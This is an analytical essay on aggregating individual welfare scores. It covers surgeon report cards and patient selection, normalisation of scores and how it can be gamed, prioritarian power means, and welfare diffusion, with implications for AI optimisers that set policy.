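Schools mostly have to accept the pupils who live nearby, but surgeons can decline to operate. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. These "report cards" were meant to help patients find good surgeons and to encourage poor ones to improve.

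An invented example shows how a published death rate can mislead. A surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2 per cent risk of dying and 10 with a 20 per cent risk, so her expected death rate is 3.8 per cent. If she turns away the ten high-risk patients, her expected rate falls to 2 per cent. But if those ten have a 30 per cent risk of dying without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 rises from 3.8 to 4.8.

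Detecting this kind of selection requires data on patients who might have had surgery as well as those who did. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used records from 1987 to 1994 of all elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack and all who had a bypass. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients they receive, because a heart attack is an emergency, whereas most bypass operations are elective.

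After the report cards, illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent relative to other states, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Illness among heart attack patients did not fall, which suggests that the change came from who got surgery and not from a healthier population. Heart attack patients also became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1 per cent. All the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

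The sicker patients did worse. Among those who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5 percent. Deaths within a year rose by 0.8 points assuming the New York report cards took effect in 1993, but did not rise significantly assuming they took effect in 1991. Hospital spending also rose, and Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

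Both states adjusted the published figures for how ill each surgeon's patients were, which ought to remove the penalty for taking hard cases. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why it may not. Doctors can see signs of illness that the adjustment leaves out. Weak surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so they can hide the difference by choosing healthy patients. And a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients even if the adjustment is right on average, because each surgeon has so few patients that a few unlucky deaths could ruin her reputation.

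Earlier studies had concluded the opposite, that New York's report cards greatly improved care. Most of them looked only at patients who had surgery, so the improvement they found could have come from healthier patients rather than better surgery. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. But the report cards also had a real benefit, because sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where treatment is probably better. When Dranove and colleagues used only three nearby states for comparison, the rise in spending was smaller and no longer significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

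Another objection is that patients also choose their surgeons. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that publishing a report card affects patients' and surgeons' choices at once, which makes them hard to separate. This is a serious problem for studies of a single hospital but less so here, because patients who move between hospitals in the same state don't make the state's bypass patients healthier overall. Some of the sickest patients may have decided against surgery themselves, but the surgeons' own answers suggest this is not the whole explanation.

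### Moving people between groups

Moving patients or pupils between groups can raise both groups' averages without making anyone better off. Suppose one hospital's patients have health scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and another's have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The means are 7 and 2.5. If the patient at 5 moves to the second hospital, the means rise to 7.5 and 3, although nobody's health has changed. The medians rise by the same amounts. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon, which also undermines the proposal to add up each generation's average.

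The physician Alvan Feinstein and colleagues named the effect in a 1985 study of lung cancer. Patients treated in 1977 survived longer, overall and at every stage of the disease, than patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. But newer scans had revealed small tumours that doctors would previously have missed, so some patients who would once have been classed as early-stage were now classed as late-stage. These patients were sicker than the rest of the early group and healthier than the rest of the late group, so average survival rose in both. When Feinstein's team grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not affect, survival was similar in the two periods.

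The mean of all nine patients in the hospital example is 5 both before and after the move. But a single mean doesn't show whether the hospitals differ, which the planner often wants to know.

Moving a pupil between groups can raise the pass rate of only one of them: the group she joins if she passes, or the group she leaves if she fails. A school can still gain if only one of its groups is at risk of missing its target. No Child Left Behind required pupils with disabilities to meet the same standard as other groups, and Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would respond by adding "ringers" to that group, such as fairly strong pupils with mild dyslexia. Schools in Florida had a reason to classify weak pupils as disabled, because their scores would not count, and the federal law also gave them a reason to classify stronger pupils as disabled, because their scores would count towards the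 disabled group's pass rate.

### Payment per person

Governments and magazines seldom score institutions by the sum of individual results, and none of the cases above does. The closest familiar arrangement is payment per person, where each additional pupil or patient adds to an institution's income.

Figlio and Getzler cite research by Cullen on Texas, where schools received more money for pupils with disabilities. She found that financial incentives could explain nearly 40 per cent of the growth in the share of pupils classified as disabled. Money is unlikely to explain the Florida results, because the state made no major changes to special-education funding in those years. The Texas finding fits the expected effect of a sum, since a school paid for each classified pupil has a reason to classify more. But unlike a sum of welfare scores, the payment rewards the number of pupils classified,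 whether or not they learn anything.

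## Putting individual scores on a common scale

A pass or a death counts the same whoever it happens to, but welfare scores often lack a common unit. Adding them up then favours whoever has the largest numbers. Suppose a planner must choose between two options for three people.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Option B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The planner picks A. If Ann had used a scale from 0 to 10, as Ben and Cal seem to have done, A's sum would be 10 and the planner would pick B. The table doesn't show whether A matters ten times as much to Ann or whether her units are a tenth of the size.

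Score normalisation means rescaling each person's scores to a common range or spread before combining them. Range normalisation replaces each score with

(score − worst) / (best − worst),

where "worst" and "best" are that person's own lowest and highest scores. Everyone's worst option is now at 0 and their best at 1. Option A gets 1 point from Ann, option B gets 2 from Ben and Cal, and the planner picks B.

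Variance normalisation subtracts a person's mean score across the options from each of their scores, then divides by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here everyone's preferred option scores +1 and the other −1, so B wins again, by 1 to −1. Range normalisation gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst scores, whereas variance normalisation gives everyone the same standard deviation. With only two options, both methods give the same result as a majority vote, so Ann loses however strongly she feels.

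### The argument for a common range

Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. Range voting works in much the same way. As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes it, each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest sum wins.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) proved that putting each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adding them is the only rule that meets weakened versions of Arrow's conditions when the options include lotteries. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler argument. It starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum, which leaves the weights open, and uses the same 0 to 1 scale. It then considers the rate at which the planner would trade a slightly higher chance of Ann's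 best option, in place of her worst, against the same change for Ben, and shows that three conditions make this rate one for one.

The first condition is that the rate depends only on Ann's and Ben's own preferences. A planner therefore cannot give Ben extra weight because his tastes are unusual, even to protect a minority. The second applies when everyone considers an option equivalent to some lottery over the other options. If people change their minds only about which lottery that is, the rate must stay the same. When people's preferences can vary widely enough, this condition keeps each person's weight constant whatever they prefer, so the planner cannot give Ann less weight for having bad taste. The third is that the planner treats everyone alike, which makes the weights equal.

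The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo consider this reasonable, since there are probably many more possible income tax codes than American citizens.

All three conditions assume that the planner knows people's preferences and nothing else about their welfare. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, uses similar conditions and concludes that all of them are needed to make different people's scores comparable, but that if she had to single one out, it would be the condition of treating everyone alike. That condition requires two people who rank every lottery the same way to get the same scores, even if one feels everything ten times as intensely.

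Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, use probabilities to measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If Ben is indifferent between an option and a 10 per cent chance of his best option with a 90 per cent chance of his worst, the first option scores 0.1. Karni and Weymark also require the planner to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else is affected. This requirement and Harsanyi's premises together make all the weights equal. They admit that they are treating people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who defended this as an ethical principle, not a scientific finding.

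### Real differences in intensity

The principle gives attractive results in some cases where the plain sum does badly. In an earlier example, a planner divided 100 units between one person who scores 2√c from a share of c and another who scores only √c because of a disability. Maximising the plain sum left the disabled person with 20 units. If each person's range runs from having nothing to having all 100 units, both rescaled scores are √c/10, and the planner gives them 50 each. The score of the utility monster, 100√c, also rescales to √c/10, so it gets one unit, like each of the 99 ordinary people.

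The same rescaling can hide an urgent need. Suppose a planner has one dose of a painkiller. Fay is in agony, and the dose would raise her score from 10 to 80. Gus has a headache, and it would raise his from 78 to 80. If the only options are to give the dose to Fay or to Gus, the rescaled score for each person is 1 if they receive it and 0 if they don't, so the planner is indifferent.

It helps to rescale over the whole range of how each life could go. If that range is 0 to 100 for both Fay and Gus, the dose is worth 0.7 to Fay and 0.02 to Gus. But this still assumes that the best and worst possible lives are equally far apart for both of them. If Fay can suffer far more deeply than Gus, her rescaled scores will not reflect it.

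If the scores in the first example were already in common units, A would be the better choice by the sum, with 100 points of welfare against 20 for B. Rescaling is therefore a substitute for comparing how much people gain, and a planner with good evidence about those gains should use that evidence instead.

### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose the planner adds an option C, which Ann scores at 0, Ben at 100 and Cal at −90. The range-normalised scores are now as follows.

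| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Option B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Option C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Adding C changes the winner from B to A, even though C comes last. The 10 points between A and B were the whole range for both Ben and Cal before C was added, and are now a tenth of it. The winner also switches to A under variance normalisation, with sums of about 1.19 for A, −0.49 for B and −0.71 for C.

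An option can have this effect even if it is no better than B for anyone. Suppose D replaces C, and Ann scores D at 0 while Ben and Cal both score it at −90. After range normalisation, A has 2.8 points, B has 2 and D has none. Ann could therefore get A chosen by proposing an option that the other two dread. *Quantifying Inefficiency* notes that Arrow saw this sensitivity to inferior options in 1951. It uses a measure that avoids the problem by setting each person's range only from options on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That would exclude D but not C, which is the best option for Ben.

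Dhillon and Mertens let the overall ranking of two options depend to some extent on other options. They drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops the ranking from reflecting how strongly people prefer one option to another. They also quote an argument that if comparisons between people have to be based on preferences, we can tell whose preference between two options is stronger only by looking at how each person compares those two with other options.

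That seems right about C. Ben's score for C shows that the choice between A and B matters little to him compared with other things that could happen. But this was true before anyone proposed C, so the planner should have accounted for it from the start.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish "narrow" methods, which rescale within each decision, from "broad" ones, which rescale across all the decisions someone might face. They prove that every narrow method of this kind can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Ann ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst, Ben ranks them X, Z, Y, and Cal ranks them Y, X, Z. If the planner compares two options at a time, each comparison is a majority vote, so Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z.

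A broad method avoids the circularity because it gives each option the same rescaled scores regardless of which other options are available. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* likewise separates the set of available acts from a reference set of outcomes. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes another proposal, which sets the utility of a "good" option at 1 and that of a "bad" one at 0.

The drawback is that the planner has to know where an option falls among everything that could happen to a person, which is much harder than comparing the available options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want to say which choice is correct, and leave open how people should find it. Anyone building an optimiser, however, needs a workable procedure, and will be tempted to set the scale using only the available options.

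Neither kind of rescaling stops people from lying. Ann cannot gain by reporting 1,000 for A instead of 100, since A is already at the top of her range. But when the options are A, B and C, Ben can claim to like B as much as C. B then gets 2 points and A gets 1.9, so Ben gets an option he scores at 10 instead of one he scores at 0. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one person is vulnerable to lying.

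### Giving everyone an equal say

Range normalisation uses only a person's best and worst options to set the scale, so one extreme option can make their preferences among all the others count for very little. Suppose there are 100 options. Dora scores half of them at 0 and half at 1. Eve scores one at −100, one at 100, and the rest at either −1 or 1. After range normalisation, the difference between a good and a bad ordinary option is 1 for Dora and 0.01 for Eve, so in most decisions Dora counts for as much as a hundred people like Eve. With variance normalisation, the differences are 2 and 0.14, so Dora counts for as much as about fourteen people like Eve.

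Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make this objection with moral theories in place of people. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She is 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is under the first. Sophie must then tell a murderer the truth even if her family dies as a result.

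Sen thought the choice of the 0-to-1 scale arbitrary and suggested an alternative that puts the worst option at 0 and makes each person's scores add up to 1. With ten options, someone who loves one and is indifferent between the others has a gap of 1 between best and worst, while someone who hates one and likes the other nine equally has a gap of only a ninth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this scale because the two patterns are mirror images and should carry equal weight.

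They propose that each theory should have an "equal say", and offer two ways to make this precise. One is to measure a person's influence by how far their scores are from the nearest set of equal scores, since someone who scores every option the same has no influence on the choice. Scores of −4 and 1 for two options are about 3.5 away from −1.5 and −1.5, while scores of 3 and 4 are only about 0.7 away from 3.5 and 3.5. For a given number of options, this straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

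But other measures of distance give other rules. The argument supports range normalisation if we measure only the largest single difference from the flat scores, and equalising the average distance from the median option if we add up all the differences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, though they concede that it isn't obviously correct.

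Their second argument is about votes. Suppose we know nothing about how the other theories score the options, and we give one theory slightly more weight. The chance that this reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the theory's scores for them. By those scores, the reversal improves the outcome by the same difference, so the expected gain is proportional to its square. The average squared difference between two options is twice the variance, so theories with equal variances have equal expected gains. To equalise only the chance of changing the outcome, we would instead equalise the average absolute difference between two options.

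Variance is the only measure that both arguments support, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour it. But each argument requires a further choice before it leads to variance, and the second also assumes that all options look alike before anyone expresses a view. That assumption is reasonable for a planner who knows nothing about what people want, but planners usually know a good deal.

### The person who wants only one thing

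Cotton-Barratt and colleagues focus on moral theories, although they think their arguments are relevant to people as well. In the forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg objects that variance normalisation can give one person complete control over a powerful AI that sums the normalised preferences of billions. In the post's example, Bob values only one option and considers all the others equally bad, whereas ordinary people have many options close to their best and many close to their worst.

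Suppose there are m options with equal weight. Bob scores his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. His mean is 1/m and his standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m. After rescaling, the gap between his favourite and everything else is therefore

m/√(m − 1),

which is about √m when m is large. Someone who scores half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a standard deviation of ½, and so a gap of 2. If k people of this kind all dislike Bob's favourite and all like some other option, Bob still wins when √m is more than about 2k.

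The following figures are the largest number of such people Bob can outvote.

| What the planner equalises | 100 options | 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 5 | 50 |
| Average difference between two options | 25 | 2,500 |
| Average distance from the median option | 49 | 4,999 |

Cederborg applies the objection to all three methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced, but variance normalisation is the least vulnerable. Under it, Bob needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outvote eight billion people. That is a huge number for a government, but 68 independent yes-or-no choices are enough to produce it. An AI choosing how to arrange the world, or which AI should succeed it, would have far more options. Bob would then get his way even if everyone else considered his favourite the worst possible outcome.

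The result depends on how the planner counts options. If Bob's favourite has a share p of the total weight, the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). With equal weights p is 1/m, but if the planner gives his favourite a quarter of the weight, the gap is only 2.3 and he outvotes one person. His influence can also change if the planner splits every option into ten versions that differ only in some trivial detail. If Bob likes all ten versions of his favourite, his gap stays the same. If he insists on one particular version, his gap becomes more than three times as large, so he gains influence by being fussy.

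Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the probabilities a decision-maker assigns before seeing any evidence. With many people, the planner needs one set of probabilities for all of them, and whoever chooses that set also decides how much influence Bob has.

Cederborg replies that an ordinary person will still have many options near the top and many near the bottom, however we count. I find this convincing when there are very many options, since almost any reasonable weighting will give each exact outcome a tiny share. It matters much less for a council choosing between ten sites for a library, where Bob's gap would be 3.3 and he would outvote one person.

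The same arithmetic can also protect people. Someone who hates one of 10,000 options and is content with the rest has the same gap as Bob, and could block that option against fifty people who would each lose 2 points without it. If the option would ruin her life, her power to block it seems like an advantage of the method. A cap on individual gaps would reduce her influence as well as Bob's.

Cederborg does not think the problem arises for moral theories. A person choosing between theories considers far fewer options and is unlikely to believe in a theory whose goal is to hurt the others, whereas some people want to hurt other people.

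### Rescaling across people

All the methods so far compare a person's scores in different options. A planner could instead compare different people's scores within one option, as when a teacher grades on a curve. To standardise our five people's scores of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the planner subtracts the mean of 6 from each and divides by the standard deviation of about 3.03. The results are −1.32, −0.66, −0.33, 0.99 and 1.32, which add up to zero.

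Standardising people's scores within each option makes the sum and mean of those scores zero in every option, as long as the scores differ at all. An optimiser that maximises the sum or mean then has no basis for choosing between options. For example, if everyone gains or loses 10 points, the mean of the original scores changes by 10, but the standardised scores stay the same.

Other versions do leave something to maximise, but they can reward making the worst-off person worse off. Suppose that person falls from 2 to −20 and nobody gains. The median of the standardised scores rises from −0.33 to 0.31, because the fall pulls the mean below the middle person's score. If the planner instead rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, their mean rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The three people in the middle score higher only because the worst-off person has fallen so far.

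The planner can solve this with a fixed reference, by recording the mean and standard deviation in some base year and using those two numbers from then on. The rescaled mean then rises by 0.33 if everyone gains a point, and falls if one person becomes miserable. When all scores go through the same formula, the mean and the median still rank the options as they did before. But the sum can rank them differently if the population changes, because the base-year mean of 6 has become its zero point. A newcomer with a score of 5 adds 5 to the original sum but subtracts 0.33 from the rescaled one.

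### Population and the middle person

Range normalisation across options removes arbitrary units and caps everyone's scores, but it also erases the difference between good and bad lives. Suppose a planner can create someone who would score −10 under one policy and −5 under another. Range normalisation turns these scores into 0 and 1. Creating her and choosing the second policy therefore adds 1 to the sum, even though her life would be bad under both policies. If the planner can also choose not to create her, she has no score under that option to rescale.

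Scoring a neutral life at 0 and an excellent one at 1 avoids this, because bad lives then have negative scores, but someone still has to decide which lives are neutral.

Rescaling also preserves the incentive to remove low scorers when only the living are counted, because anyone below the mean on the new scale still lowers it.

Rescaling does not protect people below the median either, since a planner can still lower their scores to raise the median. The ceiling at 1 limits how high the median can go. The floor at 0 limits how low their scores can go, but not how bad their lives can be, because 0 stands for the worst option in each person's range, whether that is a dull job or torture.

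## Giving extra weight to low scorers

The sum, the mean and the median give no priority to low scorers. A planner who wants to give them priority can transform every score before adding, using a curve that flattens as scores rise. With square roots, moving someone from 2 to 3 adds 0.32 to the total, while moving someone from 10 to 11 adds 0.15.

Philosophers call this approach prioritarianism. Tarsney and Thomas define it as the view that a population's value is the sum of f(s) over its members, where s is a person's score and f is increasing and concave. Concavity means that the same gain never adds more value at a higher score than at a lower one. The plain sum is the special case where f is a straight line through zero.

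Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, quotes Parfit's summary of prioritarianism: "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". How much a benefit matters depends on how badly off the person is in absolute terms, not on whether others are doing better. Suppose one person is at 100 and another at 0 when both could be at 50. An egalitarian objects to the gap between them, while a prioritarian objects that 50 points would have done more good for the second person.

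A prioritarian has to give up one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. In the earlier example, a coin toss gives either Alice or Bob 10 points and the other nothing, while option Z gives each of them 5. Summing the square roots of their points gives 3.2 for either outcome of the toss and 4.5 for Z. A planner who averages these sums over the two outcomes therefore prefers Z, although Alice and Bob are both indifferent between Z and the toss.

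Another way to favour the badly off is to give them larger weights. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, suggest that a planner could do this for people with low incomes, and point out that equal weights are also a value judgement. Unlike a concave curve, though, a fixed weight doesn't reduce a person's priority as her score rises.

### Power means

A sum of square roots is hard to interpret, because 11.8 is not a level of welfare that anybody has. Power means solve this by averaging the transformed scores and then undoing the transformation. For N people with scores s₁ to s_N, the power mean is

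M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_N^p) / N)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. In the running example, a lower p gives a lower value and gives more weight to helping the person with a score of 2.

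| | p | Value | Rise if the person at 2 gains a point | Rise if the person at 10 gains a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 4.31 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues for powers over other concave curves using conditions that are mostly standard in welfare economics. The aggregate rises when anyone's score rises, doesn't depend on who has which score, and changes smoothly. People whose scores are the same in two options don't affect which option is better, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. The aggregate must then be a function of either the sum of the scores' logarithms or the sum of the scores raised to some fixed power. Two further conditions,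 that doubling every score doubles the aggregate and that a population whose members all score 1 has an aggregate of 1, leave only power means. If narrowing the gaps between people's scores without changing the mean must never make things worse, p can be at most 1.

Cousins wanted a rule for systems that serve several groups of people, such as face recognition software that makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Such data usually record harm instead of welfare, and converting one into the other can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one model never errs on group A but errs half the time on group B, and a second errs 32 per cent of the time on both. The first model has the higher geometric mean of accuracy rates, 0.71 against 0.68. For harms, a fair p is at least 1, so that large harms get extra weight, and with p = 2 the second model does better because its power mean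 of error rates is lower, at 0.32 against 0.35.

The choice of p matters most when people differ in how much they get out of resources. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob share 100 units. Because of a disability, Alice scores only √c from c units, while Bob scores 2√c from the same amount.

| Planner maximises | Units for Alice | Units for Bob | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
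| Mean | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 61 | 39 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Minimum | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With any p above 0, the planner still gives Bob more than Alice, so a modest amount of priority only reduces the penalty for her disability. At p = 0, which is the geometric mean, the planner ignores the disability, as it did under range normalisation, and gives the utility monster the same share as everyone else. The planner compensates Alice for her disability only when p is negative.

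### Scores of zero and below

Maximising the median led a planner to turn scores of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 into 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10. The geometric mean of the new scores is zero, because their product is zero, so a planner who maximises the geometric mean would keep the original distribution. Economists often call this rule Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. For a fixed population, it ranks options the same way as the sum of logarithms, and maximising that sum never shut any producer out of the electricity grid.

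The ranking under Nash welfare also doesn't depend on the units each person uses. If the person at 2 doubles all her reports, the geometric mean of every option rises by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, whereas the ranking by sum can change.

To use the geometric mean, the planner needs to know where zero is, even when the population is fixed. Scores of 4 and 5 have a higher geometric mean than scores of 2 and 9, by 4.5 to 4.2. After adding 10 to every score, the second pair has the higher mean, by 15.1 to 14.5. The geometric mean also doesn't work with negative scores. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses power means as the objective for an AI that would make policy, for instance by setting tax rates, and assumes that everyone's utility always stays within fixed limits. These limits are usually above zero, which leaves no scores for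 lives worse than nothing.

A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. Scores of 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10 have the same geometric mean as five scores of 0, so if one patient will score zero whatever the planner does, the rule gives the planner no reason to help the other four. The problem is worse after range normalisation, which sets everyone's score for their worst option to 0. In the earlier choice between options A, B and C, each option was the worst for somebody, so the geometric mean of the rescaled scores is zero for all three.

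### One person against everyone else

The minimum also has the veto problem, because it gives every worst-off person a veto. Nobody else's score affects it, so a planner may refuse any gain to others that lowers the worst-off person's score at all. Leximin refines the minimum by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. It counts gains to better-off people, but only to break ties.

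*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) describes a choice on which prioritarianism differs from the minimum and leximin rules. Every generation is equally well off, and the present one can make a sacrifice that slightly benefits each later one. For a prioritarian, the sacrifice is right if there are enough later generations. Under the minimum or leximin, it is never right, because the present generation would become the worst off. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden call the first result the tyranny of aggregation and the second the tyranny of non-aggregation.

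Suppose the generations are equal in size and everyone is at 10. If the present generation drops to 9, everyone in each later generation gains 0.01. Maximising the sum favours the sacrifice once there are 101 later generations. The threshold is 106 for the geometric mean and 112 for the harmonic mean, so even a fairly strong priority for the worse off barely changes the decision. Only the extreme case, maximising the minimum, rejects the sacrifice however many later generations there are.

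The minimum gives equally extreme results when the population can change. It ranks a single person above any population whose worst-off member has a lower score, so one person at 2.1 is better than ten billion people at 100 plus one at 2. Asheim and Zuber, who note the same result for leximin, call the preference for a tiny, better-off population the reversed repugnant conclusion.

### Removing the worst off

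If only living people count, giving more weight to the worst-off person can also increase the reward for removing her. Removing the person at 2 from the running example has these effects.

| | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 6 | 5.14 | 4.31 | 2 |
| Without the person at 2 | 7 | 6.51 | 6.05 | 4 |
| Rise | 1 | 1.37 | 1.74 | 2 |
| Points of help with the same effect | 5 | 4.51 | 4.05 | 2 |

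The larger reward matters when removing someone harms other people. A planner who maximises the mean would remove the person at 2 if each of the other four lost less than 1 point as a result. With the geometric mean the limit is 1.25 points, and with the minimum it is 2. A rule meant to protect her therefore makes the planner accept larger losses to other people in order to remove her.

But the last row of the table shows that priority also increases the reward for helping her. Extra priority makes helping her a better option relative to removing her. It also reduces the number of people whose removal would raise the mean. Removing anyone below a power mean raises it, so removing the person at 5 raises the geometric mean but not the harmonic mean, and only removing the person at 2 raises the minimum.

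The same cut-off applies to births. A child with welfare 5 would lower the mean and the geometric mean, raise the harmonic mean, and leave the minimum unchanged. As p falls, the planner has less reason to prevent lives that are good but below average.

When the dead are still counted, giving extra weight to low scorers protects people as its supporters intend. In the earlier example of a woman killed before her lifetime score could rise from 4 to 7, her death was justified under the mean if the four other people gained more than 3 points in total. Under the geometric mean they must gain more than about 4.8 points, and under the harmonic mean more than about 8.7. Under the minimum, no gain is enough. Priority for low scorers is therefore dangerous mainly when only the living are counted. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model excludes this danger because it assumes a constant population, but a real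 government's policies affect who is alive.

### Spreading welfare thinly

A planner can avoid rewarding the removal of people by summing the transformed scores instead of averaging them. As long as f is zero for a neutral life, everyone with a life worth living adds to the total, so removing them lowers it. However, summing creates a different bad incentive.

Francis starts with ten people. It seems better for all ten to be at 49 than for five to be at 100 and five at 0, although total welfare is 10 points lower. Now suppose that in the second case the five at 0 don't exist. It is much harder to believe that ten people at 49 are better than five people at 100 and nobody else, since total welfare is still lower and everyone is worse off than any of the five would be. Yet adding up the square roots of welfare still ranks the ten higher, with a total of 70 against 50 for the five. The philosopher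 Ingmar Persson calls this implication the desirability of welfare diffusion.

The effect is large in the resource model. With 100 units and scores of √c − 1, maximising the sum of scores led to 25 people with a score of 1 each. Maximising the sum of the scores' square roots leads to 56 people with about 0.34 each, which lowers total welfare from 25 to 18.8. The planner gives up a quarter of all welfare to spread the rest among more than twice as many people. Individual welfare falls without the higher total that accompanies such a fall in the repugnant conclusion.

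Parfit replied that prioritarian principles apply only when the same people exist in every outcome, and that other choices need other principles. Francis accepts that this blocks the direct argument but builds another with only a few extra assumptions. In each step below, the numbers are the scores of everyone who exists.

- Scores of 50 and 49 are better than scores of 100 and 1. The worse-off person gains 48 and the better-off person loses 50, and any prioritarian accepts such a trade if the overall loss is small enough.
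- A single person at 100 is at least as good as two people at 50 and 49, because total welfare is higher and that person is better off than either of the two.
- So a single person at 100 is better than two people at 100 and 1.

The conclusion is that adding someone with a life worth living, at no cost to anybody, made things worse, which contradicts the Mere Addition Principle. A prioritarian who keeps this principle must reject the second step and accept that welfare diffusion is at least sometimes not worse. The argument also works with large numbers. Ten billion people start at 100. They rise to 101 as a billion people are added at 1, and then all eleven billion move to 90. Huemer used the same sequence to defend the repugnant conclusion, but here total welfare falls.

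Egalitarians can reject mere addition because the newcomer creates inequality. Francis argues that prioritarians can't give this reason, since they claim to care only about how well off each person is in absolute terms. If so, unaffected people can't change which option is better, so if adding someone at 10 is ever worse, it is always worse. Suppose one person is just below neutral and the planner considers adding a second at 10. On this view, having both people is worse than having only the first, and having only the first is worse than having two people barely above neutral, whose lives are at least good. The planner would therefore take almost 10 points from one person to move the other from just below neutral to just above it, and few prioritarians want to give the neutral line that much importance.

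A critical level above zero doesn't solve the problem either. On that version of prioritarianism, adding someone can make things worse if their life is good but below the critical level, but not if their life is excellent. Suppose one person is at 1,001 and another is at 100. Prioritarians will presumably prefer both to be at 500. If one person alone at 1,001 is at least as good as two at 500, then that person alone is also better than the original pair. Adding an excellent life at 100 would therefore make things worse, which this version rules out.

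Francis discusses several ways a prioritarian could respond to this result. Parfit suggested that problems in a harder domain need not undermine a theory in an easier one, just as puzzles about infinite quantities of happiness don't undermine theories of finite ones. Francis answers that the plain sum extends to changing populations without this problem, so it still counts against prioritarianism. Another reply is that we have no intuitive grasp of total welfare when the scores come from people's choices between lotteries. But in that case we also can't judge that a point matters more to someone at 2 than to someone at 10. If one point instead stands for a year of good life, we can make both judgements.

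Prioritarians can also accept the conclusion. How hard that is depends on how much priority they give to the worse off. Someone who would rather raise two people from 1 to 20 than one person from 20 to 100 must accept, given mere addition, that thirty billion people at 20 are not worse than ten billion at 100. Francis finds this hard to believe. But a sum of concave scores handles suffering well. It can rank a larger total of suffering spread thinly over many people above a smaller total concentrated on a few, and it counts creating one life at −10 together with one at 10 as a change for the worse, whereas the plain sum counts it as neutral. Francis also mentions a compromise that gives priority only to people below the neutral level, which keeps the advantage for suffering and avoids diffusion among good lives.

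An optimiser can't adopt Parfit's restriction, because it has to give every option a number, including options with different populations. Whoever builds it must therefore decide whether to add or average the transformed scores. Adding them favours diffusion. Averaging avoids this, but if only the living are counted, removing the worst off raises the average.

### What dividing by N does

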